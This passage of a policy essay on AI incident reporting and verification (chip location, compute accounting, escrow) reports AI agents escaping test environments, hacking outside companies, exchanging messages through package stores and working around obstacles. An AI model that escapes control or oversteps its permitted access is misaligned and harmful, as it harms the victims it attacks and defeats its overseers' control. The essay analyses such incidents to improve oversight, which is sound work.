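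Anthropic withheld more information in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had until late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That's a serious reason, and the assessment was about the pace of research, not an incident. Still, the redactions left foreign governments unable to check METR's conclusion. Incident reports can raise the same conflict between letting others check a finding and keeping useful details from competitors. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be unusually persistent, and the details of that training would interest both a safety investigator and a competitor.

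### What worked in aviation and nuclear power

Optimists point to other dangerous industries whose members report incidents despite competing and keeping secrets. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI as "security-critical", along with aviation and civilian nuclear power, and argues for compulsory reporting on that basis.

Aviation shows how useful information about a near miss can be. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots send reports to NASA, which can't punish the pilots and removes their names. The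 aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days.

The aviation reporting system works because reporters gain something from reporting and can stay anonymous among hundreds of thousands of colleagues. Anonymity would be hard to offer AI companies, because there are so few frontier developers that a report about an unreleased model escaping from a hacking test would practically identify the company. The aviation model fits individual employees, outside testers and hospitals much better.

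Aviation investigators also have easier access to evidence than AI investigators do. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft take part. The wreckage and flight recorders are usually in the investigating country. In the Medicare case, Australia had its own server, but the agent's instructions and reasoning were in OpenAI's records.

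Nuclear accident reporting is a precedent for sharing information between governments. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others at once, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident could send a significant radioactive release across their borders.

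Governments have two good reasons to comply with the convention on reporting nuclear accidents. They license their own reactors, so they usually hear about an accident quickly, and their neighbours can measure the fallout even if they don't report it. The convention is weaker when a government would rather deny an accident. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe measured a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear plants were the source, and no country admitted responsibility.

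AI only partly meets these conditions. Intrusions do cross borders and leave traces, and Hugging Face noticed one without OpenAI's help. But Australia didn't notice, and a victim who finds an intruder may not be able to tell whose agent it was. The US government can pass on only what developers tell it.

### Why those with the evidence may keep quiet

Sceptics doubt that the people who know most about incidents will report them. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry", in which developers can see most hazards first but have the least incentive to report them. In one case this year, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after a newspaper asked for comment.

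Legal risk makes this worse. OpenAI told the EU about a hack that it may not have had to report, and now faces further questions and perhaps a formal investigation. California's attorney general is investigating the same hack, and Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to say less. But saying less is also risky, because outsiders may find the incident anyway and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission can fine a developer for supplying incomplete information.

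Companies also worry about helping competitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how members used the agreement in practice. And a developer that wanted to warn a foreign government might face pressure from its own government, as Britain's temporary loss of early access suggests.

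The sceptics are right about incidents that stay inside a developer's systems, since neither precedent gives foreign governments a way to learn of them. Their case is weaker for incidents that a company has decided to disclose, such as the Medicare breach.

### Independent investigation, escalation criteria and a sharing centre

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from a British-American research organisation, recommends changes to the laws in American states and the EU. Developers would have to report near misses, preserve specified data and make it easier to tell whose agent did what. The rules would cover training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, and regulators would follow up on promised fixes and pass the lessons on to other developers. The brief also recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which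 offer some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.

In the Hugging Face case, METR couldn't examine why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue, which is probably the most useful question for preventing another breach. METR also acknowledged that it didn't want to deter companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. An investigator with legal powers wouldn't need an invitation. Safe harbours, which protect companies that report incidents, are harder to design because a company shouldn't escape paying for damage just by reporting it. Aviation's version excludes accidents and crimes. An AI version could be limited too, waiving fines for an honest early report but leaving victims free to sue.

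GovAI's proposals would help a country like Indonesia only if California or the EU passed the results on. Somebody would then have to decide which incidents deserve an international alert. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, which an official would apply in order:

- whether AI was a cause
- whether the incident falls within the rules at all
- whether it belongs on a short list for immediate escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control
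- whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents, in which case officials assess them together
- what kind of harm it did, and how severe
- whether containing it requires other countries' help
- whether it has done permanent damage across borders
- whether it was a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere

The official then escalates the incident to international coordination, sends an alert to share information or offer support, or discards it. The short list is modelled on a rule in global health, under which countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. In a trial of the criteria on ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents themselves and note that other assessors might judge some of them differently.

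The two OpenAI breaches are a useful extra test, because the researchers worked from the rules as they stood in April. The Hugging Face attack would probably go straight to escalation as a loss of control. The Medicare breach might too, but "loss of control" could also mean that a developer cannot stop its agent, and nobody has suggested that happened with Medicare. Under that reading, the breach should still at least produce an alert as a near miss, since other portals may have similar flaws.

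Assessing related incidents together might have helped even more. In May and June, OpenAI's agents repeatedly looked for ways around obstacles, first in Artifactory and then on the Medicare portal. Each event looked fairly minor, but together they showed a pattern before the July attack. Only OpenAI had the records needed to see that pattern, and it didn't find the Medicare case until August. Gomez and colleagues stress that better criteria can't make up for missing data.

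A dedicated sharing centre could help assemble such patterns across companies. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Trusted systems for sharing information about threats, incidents and lessons ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but they do not list information sharing among the recommendations that match their products.

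OpenAI told Artifactory's maker about one flaw on 6 July, and two days later the agents escaped through different flaws. A centre that shared only reports of software flaws wouldn't have prevented the escape. A broader warning that agents were using package stores to exchange messages and escape could have been useful to every developer with a similar set-up.

The centre could protect secrets by sending different details to different people. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* suggests telling the public that a review is under way, giving evaluators and officials more detail, and reserving dangerous exploit details for people who need them to fix the problem. Services Australia needed to know when the agent came, which flaw it used and which files it touched, but not how OpenAI had trained the model. Most foreign victims could probably protect themselves with that information,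 if their governments are allowed to join.

### What a pilot would have to show

The number of reports is a poor measure of whether sharing works, because a rise could mean more incidents or more honesty. A pilot should measure what people did with the reports:

- *Speed.* The victim's government should hear within about three days of discovery. Organisers could send test alerts at night and at weekends to see how long the right official takes to respond.
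- *New discoveries.* Some warnings should lead other participants to incidents they had missed, as apparently happened at Anthropic in July.
- *Repeat failures.* Developers that received a warning should suffer the same failure less often than before.
- *Coverage.* Participants should have reported most of the incidents that victims, journalists and researchers later find for themselves.

Organisers can estimate coverage with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose the pilot receives *a* reports, outsiders independently find *b* incidents, and *m* incidents are on both lists. The total is then roughly

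*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

If companies reported 40 incidents, outsiders discovered 20, and 5 were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 160, and the pilot would have caught a quarter of them. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If companies mainly report incidents that outsiders were about to find anyway, the overlap will be too large and the estimate will overstate the share that the pilot caught.

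The method also cannot measure near misses that never leave a developer's sandbox, because outsiders cannot find them. To count those, somebody would have to check a random sample of the developer's own records. If a year of sharing produced only incidents that were already public, governments could fairly conclude that the pilot had improved documentation but not monitoring.

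## How limits and agreements could be verified

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to a rule or an agreement. A pilot scheme for sharing incidents would have to rely on developers' word that they had reported everything. Exposure limits have the same problem, because a bank could tell its regulator that it can replace a model in 30 days when it can't.

How strict the checks must be depends on how hard the other party will try to cheat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between parties that spend little on cheating and fear discovery, those that spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those that don't care who finds out. A hospital filling in a form is at the mild end of this scale. Most research is about rival governments, which are much further along it. *Verifying International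 Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, found that researchers had proposed many checks but had barely studied how to combine them or put them into practice.

### How much a buyer relies on one supplier

A buyer's claim that it has limited its reliance on foreign AI is the easiest to check, because nearly all the evidence is in the buyer's own country. The buyer lists its critical functions in a register, with the model, developer, cloud company and countries behind each one. An auditor compares the register with invoices, contracts and records of which outside services the buyer's computers contacted. The auditor also picks some functions at random, blocks the supplier on a test copy of the system, and times how long the buyer takes to get a substitute working.

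EU banks already keep registers of this kind, and a regulator could add the timed tests without new technology or help from the foreign supplier. It would need to run many of them. Suppose a health service says it could restore any of its 20 critical functions within 30 days, but two would take longer. An auditor who tests five functions at random has a 45 percent chance of finding at least one of the two. Testing ten raises the chance to 76 percent.

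The main weakness is that even an honest buyer may not know about all the foreign models it relies on. For example, a hospital's scheduling software may send requests to an American model without the hospital knowing. Blocking the model would reveal this, but only if the auditor happens to test that software.

### Where chips are

Governments that restrict chip exports want to know where the chips end up. A ministry that pays a cloud company to keep reserve chips in the country would also want proof of where those chips are.

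The simplest method is to register chips and inspect the sites that hold them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity, recording each change of owner, and auditing at random. Inspectors would only need to check a sample. If 100 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that governments could set up such a system within a year if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in. New chips are fairly easy to register because fewer than 20 factories make them, but finding the millions already in use is harder.

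Signal timing is meant to make most visits unnecessary:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random message.
2. The chip signs the message with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and sends it back.
3. The server uses the signature to confirm which chip answered, and measures the delay.
4. Several servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere that fits all their measurements.

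The time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of delay adds at most 150 kilometres to the possible distance, allowing for the return journey. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Beijing, or in Kuala Lumpur with a slow connection.

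An owner can delay a chip's answers but gains little if regulators treat an unclear location as a bad one, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest. A more serious weakness is that an owner who extracted the chip's private key could have a machine somewhere else answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought that existing chips were probably not secure enough to stop the most capable governments from extracting the key, and that better chips were at least two years away. Timing is also too imprecise to show which side of a border a nearby data centre is on, though protected satellite signals, such as Galileo's, might help.

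### The American chip-location bill

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced American chips abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote disabling, and it let the Commerce Department waive some of the rules.

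Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose between several mechanisms, including signal timing and "periodic" audits. Rehman reasonably objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the chips beforehand.

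Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill with few changes. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

In March, the chip companies' industry association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to an MIT Technology Review interview reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

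On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites, and the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Those chips are a small fraction of the millions of AI chips in use.

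The software reads data from each server and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software judges location partly by signal delay. But Nvidia hasn't said exactly how it will verify locations during audits or when the requirement will start, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The same article notes that the number of chips covered doesn't measure how well the tool catches diversion. Nvidia also hasn't announced penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia's announcement is good evidence that location checks are practical on a large scale, but it doesn't show that they would stop a determined smuggler.

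### Whether a large training run is under way

Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who was using a chip or what for. Rules on training often start at 10^26 operations, the figure in the American diffusion rule and in California's law. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

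To finish the run in 90 days (7.8 million seconds), a developer would need about 32,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $139 million. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

A large training run is fairly easy to notice. The chips have to exchange huge amounts of data very quickly, so developers normally put them in one place, and they work at a steady, near-full load for weeks. The load from inference rises and falls with demand, and a company can spread it over many separate machines. Hyperstack ran a copy of Kimi K3 on just 32 chips. In 90 days, those chips could carry out 10^23 operations of further training, which might be enough to make a downloaded model better at a particular skill, such as hacking. From outside the building, this training would look much like a hospital running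 its fallback model.

Newer chips make all of this harder to detect. The table shows the effect of a chip five times as fast. Its two lower thresholds come from *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which reviews existing laws and proposed treaties.

| Size of run | Where the figure comes from | Chips needed for 90 days | With chips five times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
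| 10^26 operations | Diffusion rule, California's law | 32,000 | 6,400 |
| 10^25 | The EU AI Act's line for the riskiest models | 3,200 | 640 |
| 10^23 | The example of further training | 32 | 6 or 7 |
| 10^21 | The lowest threshold in the treaty proposals | One chip, for 29 days | One chip, for 6 days |

Better training methods have the same effect. If MIRI is right that the compute needed for a given capability falls 60-fold each year, then in a year about 540 of the older chips could match what a 10^26 run achieves today. A fixed threshold would miss that training run. Scholefield and colleagues note that treaty proposals generally include regular revisions for this reason. A threshold as low as 10^21 would catch more runs, but nobody could enforce it by monitoring data centres.

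### Accounting for every chip

The most thorough proposal for checking training is compute accounting. Each chip has a meter that counts its work, and the chip signs the readings with its private key so that nobody can alter them undetected. The data centre's operator keeps a register of the jobs the chips ran. Inspectors repeat parts of some jobs in another data centre to confirm that the register is accurate. The operator then shows that the chip time not accounted for by the registered jobs is too little for a forbidden training run.

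Suppose a site has 50,000 H100s. In 90 days they provide 4.5 million chip-days, and the 10^26 run needs 2.9 million. Once the operator has accounted for 36 percent of the chips' time, too little is left for the run. But Colossus 2, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could do the whole run in under two days, or spread it over 90 days using about 2 percent of its capacity. Its operator would have to account for 98 percent to rule the run out. Compute accounting is therefore less convincing the more compute a country has, and least convincing in the United States, which other countries would most want to check.

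Chips already measure many of the quantities needed to verify how they are used, but O'Gara and colleagues list secure metering among the problems that researchers still have to solve. Checking a job by repeating it also requires a data centre that both sides trust with their code, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

Inspectors could measure a site's electricity use and network traffic instead of looking at its code. A government could probably disguise training from this check by accepting some loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart think the readings would be more reliable if inspectors saw the code once, recorded the normal pattern, and later looked for departures from it.

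They are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. An operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras. A single group would need 62 years for a training run of 10^26 operations but could still run models that answer written questions. This method needs little new technology, although the slow links could prevent work with images and video. It also wouldn't stop small-scale further training, since one group could do 10^23 operations in about 23 days.

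A developer could also split a training run between several sites. In the example, seven sites with 5,000 chips each would be enough, and methods for training over slow connections are improving. Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that tracking chips from the factory is better for smaller sites.

### Whether incident reports are complete

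Checking a developer's incident reports requires reliable records, outsiders who can search them, and staff who feel safe speaking up. The developer would save its agents' instructions, reasoning and actions for a fixed period. Each day it would calculate a fingerprint of that day's records, a short code that changes if anyone edits them, and give it to an outside body. Evaluators could later confirm that the records were unchanged, search them, and compare them with the developer's reports. Signed readings from the chips could also show whether the records left out some of the chips' work.

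Developers could start saving and fingerprinting records now because the technology is standard, but searching the records is harder. In July, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 test runs and found three break-ins. A random sample of 10,000 runs would have had only about a 20 percent chance of including any of the three. Evaluators would have to search every run with software and read whatever it flagged, and they would miss anything it didn't flag.

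Governments can also collect their own evidence. Britain's AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents across ten of its test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). If an institute regularly finds such behaviour, it has good reason to question a developer that reports none.

But when Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, they found that almost no public body for evaluating AI had the power to act on its findings. They also found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine small, related incidents. A developer can therefore report everything the law requires and still leave out the most useful warnings.

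Whistleblowers can reveal things that nobody wrote down. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for a wide range of claims. The US Senate passed a bill in May that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines and protect them from retaliation, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also require officials to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. A similar law for concealed AI incidents could work well, but only if the fines were big enough for the reward to justify risking a career. The law would also have to let employees speak to foreign governments, or Australia might still not hear about the next breach.

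### Whether promised access will last

All these checks compare a claim with something that already exists, such as a building, a chip or a file. They can't verify a promise of access next year, because keeping it depends on a decision that nobody has made yet. American officials may sincerely assure India that they won't cut off its access, and their successors may do so anyway.

A customer might at least be able to verify which model it is getting now. Some chips have a secure enclave, a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read. In principle, an enclave could confirm that an ally's requests run on the same weights as an American customer's, which would address the worry about a supplier secretly providing a worse version. The confirmation would no longer hold once the supplier changed the weights.

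A treaty wouldn't guarantee access either. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that many treaties let members withdraw, though some require them to explain what extraordinary events forced them to. If nobody can physically stop a great power from breaking an agreement, Finke thinks the main deterrent is damage to its reputation.

Notice periods could still be useful. Finke recommends four months' notice for a treaty limiting AI development, less than most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required. Four months' notice of a cut-off would give the hospital that sorts urgent scans the 90 days it needs to replace its model, unless the treaty made an exception for emergencies.

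### Substitutes for trust

Since buyers can't verify the promise, they are better off relying on it less. A copy of the weights on local machines is the strongest protection, because the buyer can test it now. For closed models, the nearest equivalent is escrow. The developer gives a trustee an encrypted copy of the weights, and the trustee releases the key after an agreed event, such as ten days without service. Businesses have long used escrow for ordinary software in case a supplier goes bankrupt.

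The encrypted copy could survive a government order only if it were already in the buyer's country and the trustee were beyond the reach of the developer's government. The trustee would also need to test each new version, since a damaged or outdated file is of little use. The US government could still forbid the deposit, or punish the developer if the trustee released the key. BIS removed its standing control on closed weights in November, so a developer may find it easier to make such a deposit now than during the next emergency. The developer would still worry about theft, and would probably charge a lot for the risk.

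Penalties are weaker, because a supplier usually owes nothing when the law forces it to stop. Insurance that paid out whatever the cause would cover these stoppages, but it wouldn't restore the service. The hospital that sorts urgent scans would lose $720,000 in an 18-day suspension. If the chance of such a suspension is 10 percent a year, a fair annual premium would be $72,000. A real insurer would charge considerably more, since a single order could trigger every policy at once.

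Rehearsing a switch to a stored model costs less and deals with the actual problem. If a hospital uses its stored model for a day every few months and the model works, the hospital can tell its regulator how long a replacement takes without predicting what the US government will do. Rehearsals help much less with cyber defence, where no stored model is good enough.

### Verification and secrecy

The checks that reveal the most about training and incidents also expose the most secrets. Repeating a training job requires its code, and searching an agent's records can show how a developer trained it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that working with a rival could leak sensitive information, improve the rival's AI, or give the rival a chance to hide a back door in shared equipment.

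They nevertheless consider verification one of the safer subjects for joint research. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, is a useful model. The country being observed can inspect the aircraft first, and the cameras on board can't exceed an agreed resolution.

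AI checks could limit what inspectors see in the same way. A chip could report which country it is in but not which building, or how much work it did but not what the task was. A trusted data centre could repeat a job and report only yes or no. Both sides would still have to trust the device that produces the answer, and neither will want to rely on one the other designed.

Governments can start verifying limits on dependence well before they can verify limits on training, because secrecy is a much smaller obstacle. For example, an auditor can time a hospital's switch to another model without seeing any developer's code.

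### A new way to cut others off

The strongest hardware checks could make a dependent state more vulnerable. O'Gara and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which a regulator issues each chip a digital licence for a set amount of computation. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the regulator issues another. This would enforce an agreement very effectively, but it would also remove the main advantage of owning chips, which is that they keep working after an embargo. If licences lasted about 30 days, a foreign government could shut down a ministry's data centre within a month by refusing to renew them.

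Nobody has proposed this for all exports, and the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act didn't require remote disabling. But someone abroad who can update a reporting system could later make it disable chips as well. Scher and Thiergart consider remote updating by an international authority useful, which it would be for arms control. Nvidia, and potentially the American government, can also learn from location reports where a customer's machines are. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June that advanced data centres need "continuing support", according to The Next Web (2026). He was talking about smuggled chips, but Washington could presumably order the company to stop supporting legal ones, even if they had no remote switch.

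Sharing control of the licences could raise or lower the risk of a shutdown, depending on how many governments must approve renewal. Suppose five governments each have a 3 percent chance of refusing renewal in a given year, independently of the others. If all five must approve, the chance of a shutdown is about 14 percent. If any three are enough, it falls to roughly 3 in 10,000. Allies often act together, so the real chance under a majority rule would be higher, but that rule would still be much safer for the buyer than a single American licence.

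A good argument for accepting some checks comes from O'Gara and colleagues, who think that reliable location reports could let companies keep selling to countries that might otherwise face export controls. Malaysia and Brazil now face that problem. One of Martin's interviewees, a server seller with customers in Malaysia, said his company would gladly install Nvidia's tool if it helped them get approval. Belfield would go much further and allow chip exports only to countries whose AI regulation an international agency had certified. That would give governments a strong reason to cooperate, but it would also make verification another condition that a producer state could use against them.

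A dependent state could reasonably accept inspections and location reports but refuse remote disabling and require its consent for any update to the reporting software. It would also need an exception for its most sensitive systems, such as military servers with no outside connection. These servers are the best protection against a cut-off, but they can't answer a timing signal over the internet, so inspectors would have to visit them in person. Visits are slower but give nobody abroad a way to turn the servers off.
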